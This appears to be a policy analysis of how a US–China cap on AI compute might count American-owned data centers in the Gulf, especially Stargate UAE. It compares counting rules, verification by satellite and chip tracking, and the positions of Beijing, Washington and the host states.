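The UAE's reported plan to replace the single campus with a network of sites wouldn't hide much from satellites unless the sites were very small. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because a data center of that size needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. They cite an image classifier that found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. With newer chips, 10 megawatts could power 13,000 to 22,000 H100-equivalents, so the amount of compute a site can hold while staying below the threshold is growing.

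To keep every site under 10 megawatts, G42 would have to split Stargate UAE's first phase into more than 20 sites and the full 5-gigawatt campus into more than 500. Nobody has reported plans on that scale. Each new site would add security, staffing and networking costs. Fifty halls of 100 megawatts each would survive a missile attack better than one campus but would still be easy to see.

Building a data hall inside a mountain would hide it, but the operator would still have to get rid of the heat. A 100-megawatt hall gives off about 100 megawatts of heat, day and night. Cooling towers or large vents on a hillside would be conspicuous, and the draft treaty of November 2025 would let parties use thermal imaging to check on each other. A hall near the coast in Fujairah could perhaps discharge its heat into the sea, which would be harder to spot. None of the studies examines underground halls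 in detail, so confidence about them should be low.

Satellite images could reveal an underground hall but not how many chips it held. Power records would give a better estimate, but in the UAE they would have to come from the government, which controls the utilities and would presumably have approved the hall. Purchase records might be the best source, because almost every chip in the hall would have come from a few suppliers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors tracking chips from the factory onward over searching for secret data centers.

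Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. A facility with 100,000 would equal about 0.6% of the computing power American companies owned at the end of 2025, but more than 5% of what China probably owned. Ten of them would raise China's total by over half. Washington therefore has more reason than Beijing to worry about small secret sites, while Beijing has more reason to worry about large, open ones that the rules don't count.

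### Combining the rules

Companies can evade a location test by moving abroad and any other single test by changing a contract, so negotiators would probably combine several tests. To compare the options, the table again uses the hall with 1 million H100-equivalents in the UAE, but now Emirati customers use a fifth of it and American companies use the other 800,000. All the options keep the limit of 10 million, and the table assumes that American companies fill every allowance and hide nothing.

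| Design | Compute American companies can use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips that meet any one test | 9.8 million | Counts some chips for both countries |
| Count the hall, minus the Emirati share | 10 million | Invites inflated claims about local use |
| Allow 500,000 offshore on top of the limit | 10.5 million | Still needs a definition of American compute |
| Limit the UAE to 500,000 in total, and count the rest by location | 10.4 million | Companies can go to another host |

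If a chip counts as American whenever it is in the United States or an American company owns, operates or uses it, a company can't remove an overseas data center's chips from the US count just by selling the data center. It would also have to replace the operator and hide its own use of the chips. That makes evasion more expensive and involves more people who might reveal it. A company that did all three would still evade the rule, so the rule's effectiveness depends on how well the chips' users can be traced.

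The drawback is overcounting. The whole Gulf hall would count against the American allowance even though Emiratis use part of it. An American-owned hall in Malaysia with a Chinese tenant would count in full for both countries, so together they could have only 19 million H100-equivalents instead of the 20 million the caps allow. Overcounting is tolerable under a fixed ceiling, and some negotiators may even like the penalty on cross-border rentals, but under a ratio it would distort the comparison.

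Subtracting the host's share is fairer to the UAE and would make the cap easier to defend there. A proposal for slowing AI development on the blog Continuations would let other countries build more gigawatt-scale data centers to serve their own people. The deduction could be set at one-fifth, G42's share of the chips in the reported 2025 deal. But G42 could rent its share to an American developer, so inspectors would have to check who used the chips as well as who received them. If the developer claimed that half the hall was for local customers and then used all of it, the effective US total would rise to 10.5 million. A maximum deduction of one-fifth would limit the excess to 200,000.

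A separate offshore allowance would permit a fixed amount of compute abroad. Both countries could have one, and China's would cover rentals in Malaysia and Indonesia. The parties would still disagree about whether particular halls counted against the allowance, but the allowance would be small, and an honest mistake about a tenth of the offshore chips would shift the total by only 50,000. A company that hid an entire hall would still gain all of that hall's compute, so the allowance would require registration and inspection of every large foreign site used by the companies it covered.

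A ceiling on total compute in each host state is the simplest rule to verify, because inspectors would not need to know who leases the compute, but either the host would have to agree to it or the United States would have to impose it through its chip exports. Whenever an American company expanded in the UAE, the Emiratis would have less room under the ceiling for their own growth, which might make them a useful check on American claims.

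But a ceiling for the UAE alone would mostly send companies elsewhere. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay drops the United States to fifth place, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. A company that had reached the ceilings in both the United States and the UAE would still have at least three reasonable places to build. If ten countries each had a ceiling of 500,000 H100-equivalents and American companies used four-fifths of each, they would have 4 million beyond their limit at home. Host ceilings would therefore need to cover every country where a large data center makes commercial sense, or be combined with a fixed allowance for total offshore compute.

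## Statements and conduct: what Beijing, Washington and the host states might accept

The two governments have never negotiated a compute cap, so a forecast of what they would accept has to start from what they have said and done about related matters. Beijing mostly complains about American chip rules that reach into other countries, which fits a cap that counts compute by location. But counting by owner would better serve its interest in a smaller American total. Washington's export rules depend on where a company is headquartered, which fits counting by owner, but Washington would gain from a cap that ignored American-owned chips in the Gulf.

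### Beijing on chips abroad

China's clearest statements are about the November 2026 US rule on remote access, which restricts chips for overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies. On November 17, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between China and other countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry made the same complaint that day and threatened countermeasures if the US persisted.

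On this view, Washington has no right to interfere when ByteDance rents chips in Malaysia. A Chinese negotiator who applied the same principle to a cap would count compute by location, so OpenAI's chips in Abu Dhabi would count as Emirati. But Beijing is objecting to rules that Washington imposes on it, and the principle might not apply to a treaty that China had agreed to.

Beijing has been careful about how far it takes the dispute. On November 13, before the rule came out, a Bloomberg reporter asked whether such restrictions would break the trade truce. Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied only that China opposed the abuse of export controls and that both sides should carry out what their leaders had agreed (The Paper's *美方正推动新法案阻止中国公司远程使用美国境外算力* (2026)). Xi met Trump two days after the commerce ministry's threat. Xinhua's official account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued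 efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention chips.

At that meeting Xi said the two countries should work together on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. He also said relations rested on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Neither his reported remarks nor the ministries' November statements mention a limit on compute. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) doesn't discuss one either, although it covers chip controls at length. Any claim about how Beijing would see a cap is therefore an inference.

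### Nuclear talks as a guide

China's reason for staying out of nuclear arms control could also apply to compute. In October 2026 foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China's nuclear forces were on a completely different scale from those of the United States and Russia, so asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible. She also said the US had a special responsibility to disarm first (China News Service's *特朗普称美国正与俄罗斯、中国就无核化进行对话 外交部回应* (2026)).

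The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2026 China had 620 nuclear warheads and the United States 5,042, according to Vesti.az's *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении* (2026). That American lead of about 8 to 1 is close to the US lead of about 9 to 1 in compute counted by owner at the end of 2025.

If Beijing reasoned the same way about compute, it would reject a freeze at current levels and ask the United States to cut first. It might object less to an equal cap. If each country were limited to 15 million H100-equivalents, China could expand its compute eightfold before reaching the cap, and it would receive chips for signing. The nuclear precedent is therefore stronger evidence that China would reject a ratio, such as the House committee's 10%, than that it would reject equal limits.

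China sometimes agrees to talk about nuclear risks without accepting numerical limits. In Shenzhen, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing those risks but gave no timetable and made no arms control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). The AI dialogue could easily produce talks without limits too.

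For decades, China has called on nuclear powers to withdraw the warheads they keep in other countries. The parallel with data centers is loose, because American warheads in Europe belong to the US government and are there partly because of Europe's location. Still, China's position on warheads would make it awkward for Beijing to sign an agreement that ignored American compute abroad.

### Chinese researchers on monitoring

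*The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, examines a leaked draft US rule on chip exports that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026. Under the draft, a company buying more than 1,000 GB300 chips would have needed prior approval. The researchers expected that the buyer would also have had to disclose who leased its compute and perhaps let American officials inspect its servers. For purchases above 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI. The paper treats the 2025 deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia as the pattern that the draft would have extended.

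Under such conditions, the Fudan University paper argues, a data center would stand on the host's soil but Washington would increasingly treat it as a US "enclave". Chinese negotiators could use that description to argue that American conditions make Stargate UAE a strong candidate for a US enclave, so the US total should include it. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, and its examples are European and Southeast Asian countries that want their own AI infrastructure.

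The paper objects that monitoring would provide transparency in only one direction. An inspector checking a mutual cap would need much of the same information, including tenants and server locations, but American companies would have to supply it too. That might answer the objection about fairness without resolving the concern about trust. The paper also raises concerns about American bills that would require chips to report their location, and in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20. Beijing would probably be less likely to accept a cap that relied on tracking features in American chips than one that relied on cameras and inspectors.

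### Would equal limits look false without the Gulf?

Suppose both countries accept a limit of 15 million H100-equivalents, counted by location, and American companies then put another 4.6 million in Abu Dhabi, their share of the full campus under the 2025 draft. If China's compute doubled every year from 1.8 million at the end of 2025, it would reach the limit in about three years. From then on, the campus would give American companies a 31% lead under an agreement meant to make the two sides equal.

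Chinese planners could foresee this before signing, because the campus is public knowledge. China could build abroad too, but Washington can refuse to license the chips. A deal that set the same cap for both countries but counted more of China's compute than America's would also be hard to reconcile with Xi's "reciprocity", and it would give anyone in Beijing who disliked the deal for other reasons a simple objection.

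China might, however, want chips more than parity. It asked for looser controls in 2025, and Moscow eventually accepted equal totals in SALT that left out American aircraft in Europe. But China has been slow to buy the chips on offer. Around the time of the May summit, the Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to a Fudan University paper published in late May. The full 750,000 or so would have raised China's total compute by about 40%, but Nvidia had not delivered any by the time the paper appeared. In November, Bessent was still describing a lack of orders, AsiaOne reported.

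Trump said that China had chosen not to buy the chips because it wanted to develop its own. In a Fudan University paper, three research assistants put more of the blame on American conditions. These include a share of the revenue for the US government and testing in the United States, where Chinese buyers fear someone could tamper with the chips. The research assistants also note that Chinese designs made up more than 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, and they argue that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. Their paper isn't a statement of government policy, but their explanation is consistent with the slow sales.

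Washington would want any chip relief under a cap to be conditional, so that it could stop deliveries if China broke the limits. An offer of H200s alone therefore probably wouldn't persuade Beijing to overlook American data centers in the Gulf. To match the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that American companies could own on the campus, China would need about 2 million B200s, which Washington doesn't let it buy.

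Chinese companies also use compute abroad, and rented roughly 1 million H100-equivalents there before the November rule. If compute counted toward the user's country, OpenAI's use in Abu Dhabi would count toward the US total and ByteDance's use in Johor toward China's. Beijing might therefore prefer to exclude both sides' offshore compute. That preference would weaken if the November rule ended most of the rentals, because China would then have less to lose from a count that included American sites abroad. An American offer to relax the rule, which would let Chinese companies rent more, might be worth more to Beijing than another batch of H200s.

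A Chinese official might also care much more about the 11 million to 15 million H100-equivalents already in the United States than about a campus in the Gulf. On current projections, the full campus would equal only 4% to 9% of American-owned compute at the end of 2027. This is a good reply if the limits are unequal, because Beijing would already be bargaining over a large gap and could ask for a higher Chinese limit to offset the Gulf. It works less well if the limits are equal, because they would eventually remove the American lead at home, and the whole lead would then consist of whatever compute American companies had abroad.

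Beijing could therefore plausibly refuse an equal cap because it excluded US firms' data centers in the Gulf. If the limits were unequal, Beijing would be more likely to refuse over the size of the difference between them or the terms for easing chip export controls than over the Gulf.

### What counting offshore compute would cost Beijing

The table compares what each rule would add to the two totals, using the central estimate of 5.75 million H100-equivalents for the full campus.

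| Counting rule | Added to the US total by the campus | Added to China's total by its companies' compute abroad |
|---|---|---|
| By location | 0 | 0 |
| By owner | 4.6 million | Chips that Chinese subsidiaries own; no good estimate |
| By operator | Up to 5.75 million | About 0.1 million |
| By user | 4.6 million, if only non-American customers use G42's fifth | About 1 million, if the rentals continue |

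Under equal ceilings, counting by user would use up 4.6 million H100-equivalents of American companies' allowance and 1 million of Chinese companies', so Beijing should favor it. Under the House committee's 10% ratio, however, it would leave China more than half a million H100-equivalents worse off than if neither side's offshore compute counted. The campus would raise China's allowance by 460,000, but the rentals would use up 1 million.

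Counting by owner looks best for Beijing on these figures, since most of the compute Chinese companies use abroad belongs to someone else. But American companies could keep chips out of the US total by selling them to G42 and leasing them back. The rule would also depend on where a parent company is headquartered, the same test Beijing objects to in American export rules.

Smuggled chips, which make up more than a third of China's total by Epoch AI's median estimate, would be a problem under every rule because Beijing doesn't acknowledge them. When reporters asked in November about H200s at Northwestern Polytechnical University, Mao said she was not aware of the situation, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). The next day she gave much the same answer to a Bloomberg reporter who asked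 about banned Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data center, The Paper reported. If Beijing declared such chips, it would contradict itself and expose the buyers to American penalties. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date would help, though members of Congress might call it a reward for smuggling.

### Washington's case for leaving the Gulf out

The Trump administration wants American companies to build abroad. In March 2026, according to Fudan University, the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose export packages that combine chips, data center equipment, models and applications. A cap that counted American-owned sites abroad would limit the exports the government is promoting, because a company that exported a data hall to the UAE would use up allowance it could have used in Ohio.

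Washington might also want to exempt Gulf data centers because doing so would protect its relationships there. The Middle East Institute sees the 2025 chip approvals for G42 and Humain as a legal mechanism for a much larger buildup and a way for American companies to reach customers in Asia and Africa. It wants to repeat the arrangement in the rest of the Gulf, East Africa and South Asia. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that the deals could tie Gulf states more closely to American technology and direct their money toward American priorities. But if other regions copied the arrangement, far more than one campus would fall outside the cap.

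The argument that Gulf data centers help America outbuild China would be the most awkward one for American negotiators. If Gulf partnerships expand America's "aggregate compute capacity", as a Middle East Institute memo argues, then the Gulf sites are part of the American compute that a cap would be meant to limit. American officials could hardly make that argument at home and then tell Beijing that the chips are Emirati. The memo is a think tank's view and doesn't commit the government, but Chinese negotiators could quote it.

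Trump may not want any cap. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### Washington's case for counting the Gulf

*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) describes dangers that exempting overseas sites from a cap could increase, though it doesn't discuss caps. Foreign spies or insiders could steal model weights from a site. Local law could compel a company to disclose data. If much of American AI depended on one host country, that country's government could use the dependence as leverage in a dispute, and moving the infrastructure would be expensive and slow. An agreement with the host also can't guarantee a site's physical safety, as Iran's drones showed in March 2026.

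A cap that exempted offshore compute would encourage companies to take these risks, because the Gulf would be one of the few places where they could still grow. Counting the offshore sites would remove that incentive. Washington could also limit the sites on its own through export licenses, but it would then get nothing from China in return. Anyone who already wants fewer frontier data centers in the Gulf should prefer to trade limits on them for a Chinese concession.

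Brookings considers some foreign hosting acceptable and wants to work out which workloads can go to which countries and under what conditions. It treats sites for developing frontier models, including inference for research, as more sensitive than sites that serve users. A compromise could build on that distinction by counting development sites in full and giving some allowance for sites that serve local customers, if inspectors could tell them apart.

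Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards attacked AWS's site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. The claim may be propaganda, but the attack shows that an adversary can treat a data center as American wherever it is. Brookings says the planned Gulf clusters could be among America's strategic assets.

### Who would negotiate it

The US and China have so far kept their AI dialogue separate from their dispute over chips. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that chip export controls were not part of the talks when Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in September. A deal that traded compute limits for relief from chip controls would have to combine the two issues. After the May summit, Fudan University expected technical talks on chips in phases and no sweeping relaxation of the controls.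 That would at least be compatible with a cap under which chips were released in stages.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* doubts that either government is ready for a treaty. On both sides, the officials who understand advanced models are often not the ones with authority. It expects a process of at least one to two years, leading to technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures. Counting chips requires less expertise in evaluating models. The Commerce Department, which writes the chip rules, already has much of the relevant data, but Treasury leads the dialogue.

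Treasury and Commerce don't always agree. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trump may therefore be willing to trade some export enforcement for good relations. Congress looks less willing. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licenses for advanced chips sold to China. A cap that offered Beijing more chips could fail in Washington before anyone discussed data centers in the Gulf.

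### What the host states stand to lose

In 2025 Washington promised the UAE a 5-gigawatt campus and Saudi Arabia about 1 gigawatt of compute. In return, the UAE has already accepted the removal of Huawei equipment and committed about $1.4 trillion to American energy and AI projects over ten years, according to Fudan University.

A cap signed soon would affect planned data centers more than finished ones. At Epoch AI's estimate of $37.9 billion for Stargate UAE's gigawatt, the full campus would cost about $190 billion, and about $150 billion of that would be for phases after Stargate UAE. An exemption for the first gigawatt would protect most of what G42 has built. The UAE's concessions would be harder to undo, since it can't easily rebuild its ties with Huawei or withdraw money from projects in Texas. Emirati leaders could fairly say that Washington had changed the terms after they had made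 those concessions.

The counting rule would also affect demand for the host states' computing capacity. If the cap counted compute by location, American companies at their limit would compete for space in the Gulf, probably raising rents there. Counting by owner would favor chips owned by G42 or Humain over those owned by Microsoft or Amazon. If the cap counted compute by user, American customers would have no reason to pay extra for a Gulf location or Gulf-owned chips.

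G42's automatic access to chips ends in April 2027 unless it becomes an American company or Washington extends its approval. Under an ownership rule, becoming American would preserve that access but bring G42's chips under the US cap. The more tightly the cap limited American companies, the more G42 would gain from staying Emirati and keeping its chips outside it.

Saudi Arabia has less capacity that a cap could leave unused, because Humain is still raising money for most of its planned 6 gigawatts. Its main interest is room to grow. A count by user could easily leave out chips that serve customers in the kingdom, but it would hurt plans built around xAI and other American tenants.

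Both countries may also value American data centers as a source of protection. In the two days before the Shenzhen meeting, American jets struck an Iranian missile launch site on Qeshm Island and Kuwait activated its air defenses (Khalid 2026, *Shenzhen Left the Gulf Out of Its Peace Declaration*). The declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin did not mention Iran. Gulf rulers have reason to fear that large powers will settle matters without them, and a campus full of American-owned chips gives Washington another reason to defend Abu Dhabi. Brookings lists this as a drawback, since concentrating AI clusters abroad could lead to new American security commitments.

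### Binding a host that has not signed

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty between Washington and Beijing could create legal duties for the UAE only if the UAE accepted them in writing. The two governments could still make something the UAE wants conditional on its acceptance.

Chip supply is the obvious source of US leverage over the Gulf states. When the Gulf deals were new, Lawfare argued that only the United States could supply advanced chips on the scale the Gulf wanted, and that it could ask for concessions in return, such as limits on Gulf investment in Chinese AI. Washington could also demand a chip registry, inspections or a ceiling on American use, and would have the most leverage before the chips are delivered. The July 2026 rule reduced that leverage by removing individual licenses, but G42's expiry date gives Washington an early chance to add conditions.

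Chinese companies also provide cloud and data services to Gulf governments. Lawfare reports that the UAE's government services platform, TAMM, runs on Tencent's cloud, and that Huawei's cloud division is helping the Saudi government build a data platform. These systems may contain few AI chips, but a cap that counted compute by operator would still require data on them. Beijing would then have to ask the same governments for access, and it could offer to exempt these systems if Washington exempted Microsoft's.

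China has some influence as a large buyer of Gulf oil. It probably would not risk those supplies over a data center count, but it could make a registry easier for the UAE to accept by saying that Chinese companies would follow the same rules. Emirati officials would probably still prefer inspectors from a third country to Americans or Chinese. They might also agree to declare chips at a few named sites, as NATO countries agreed to inspections of American missile bases in 1987, without accepting any limit on Emirati-owned compute.
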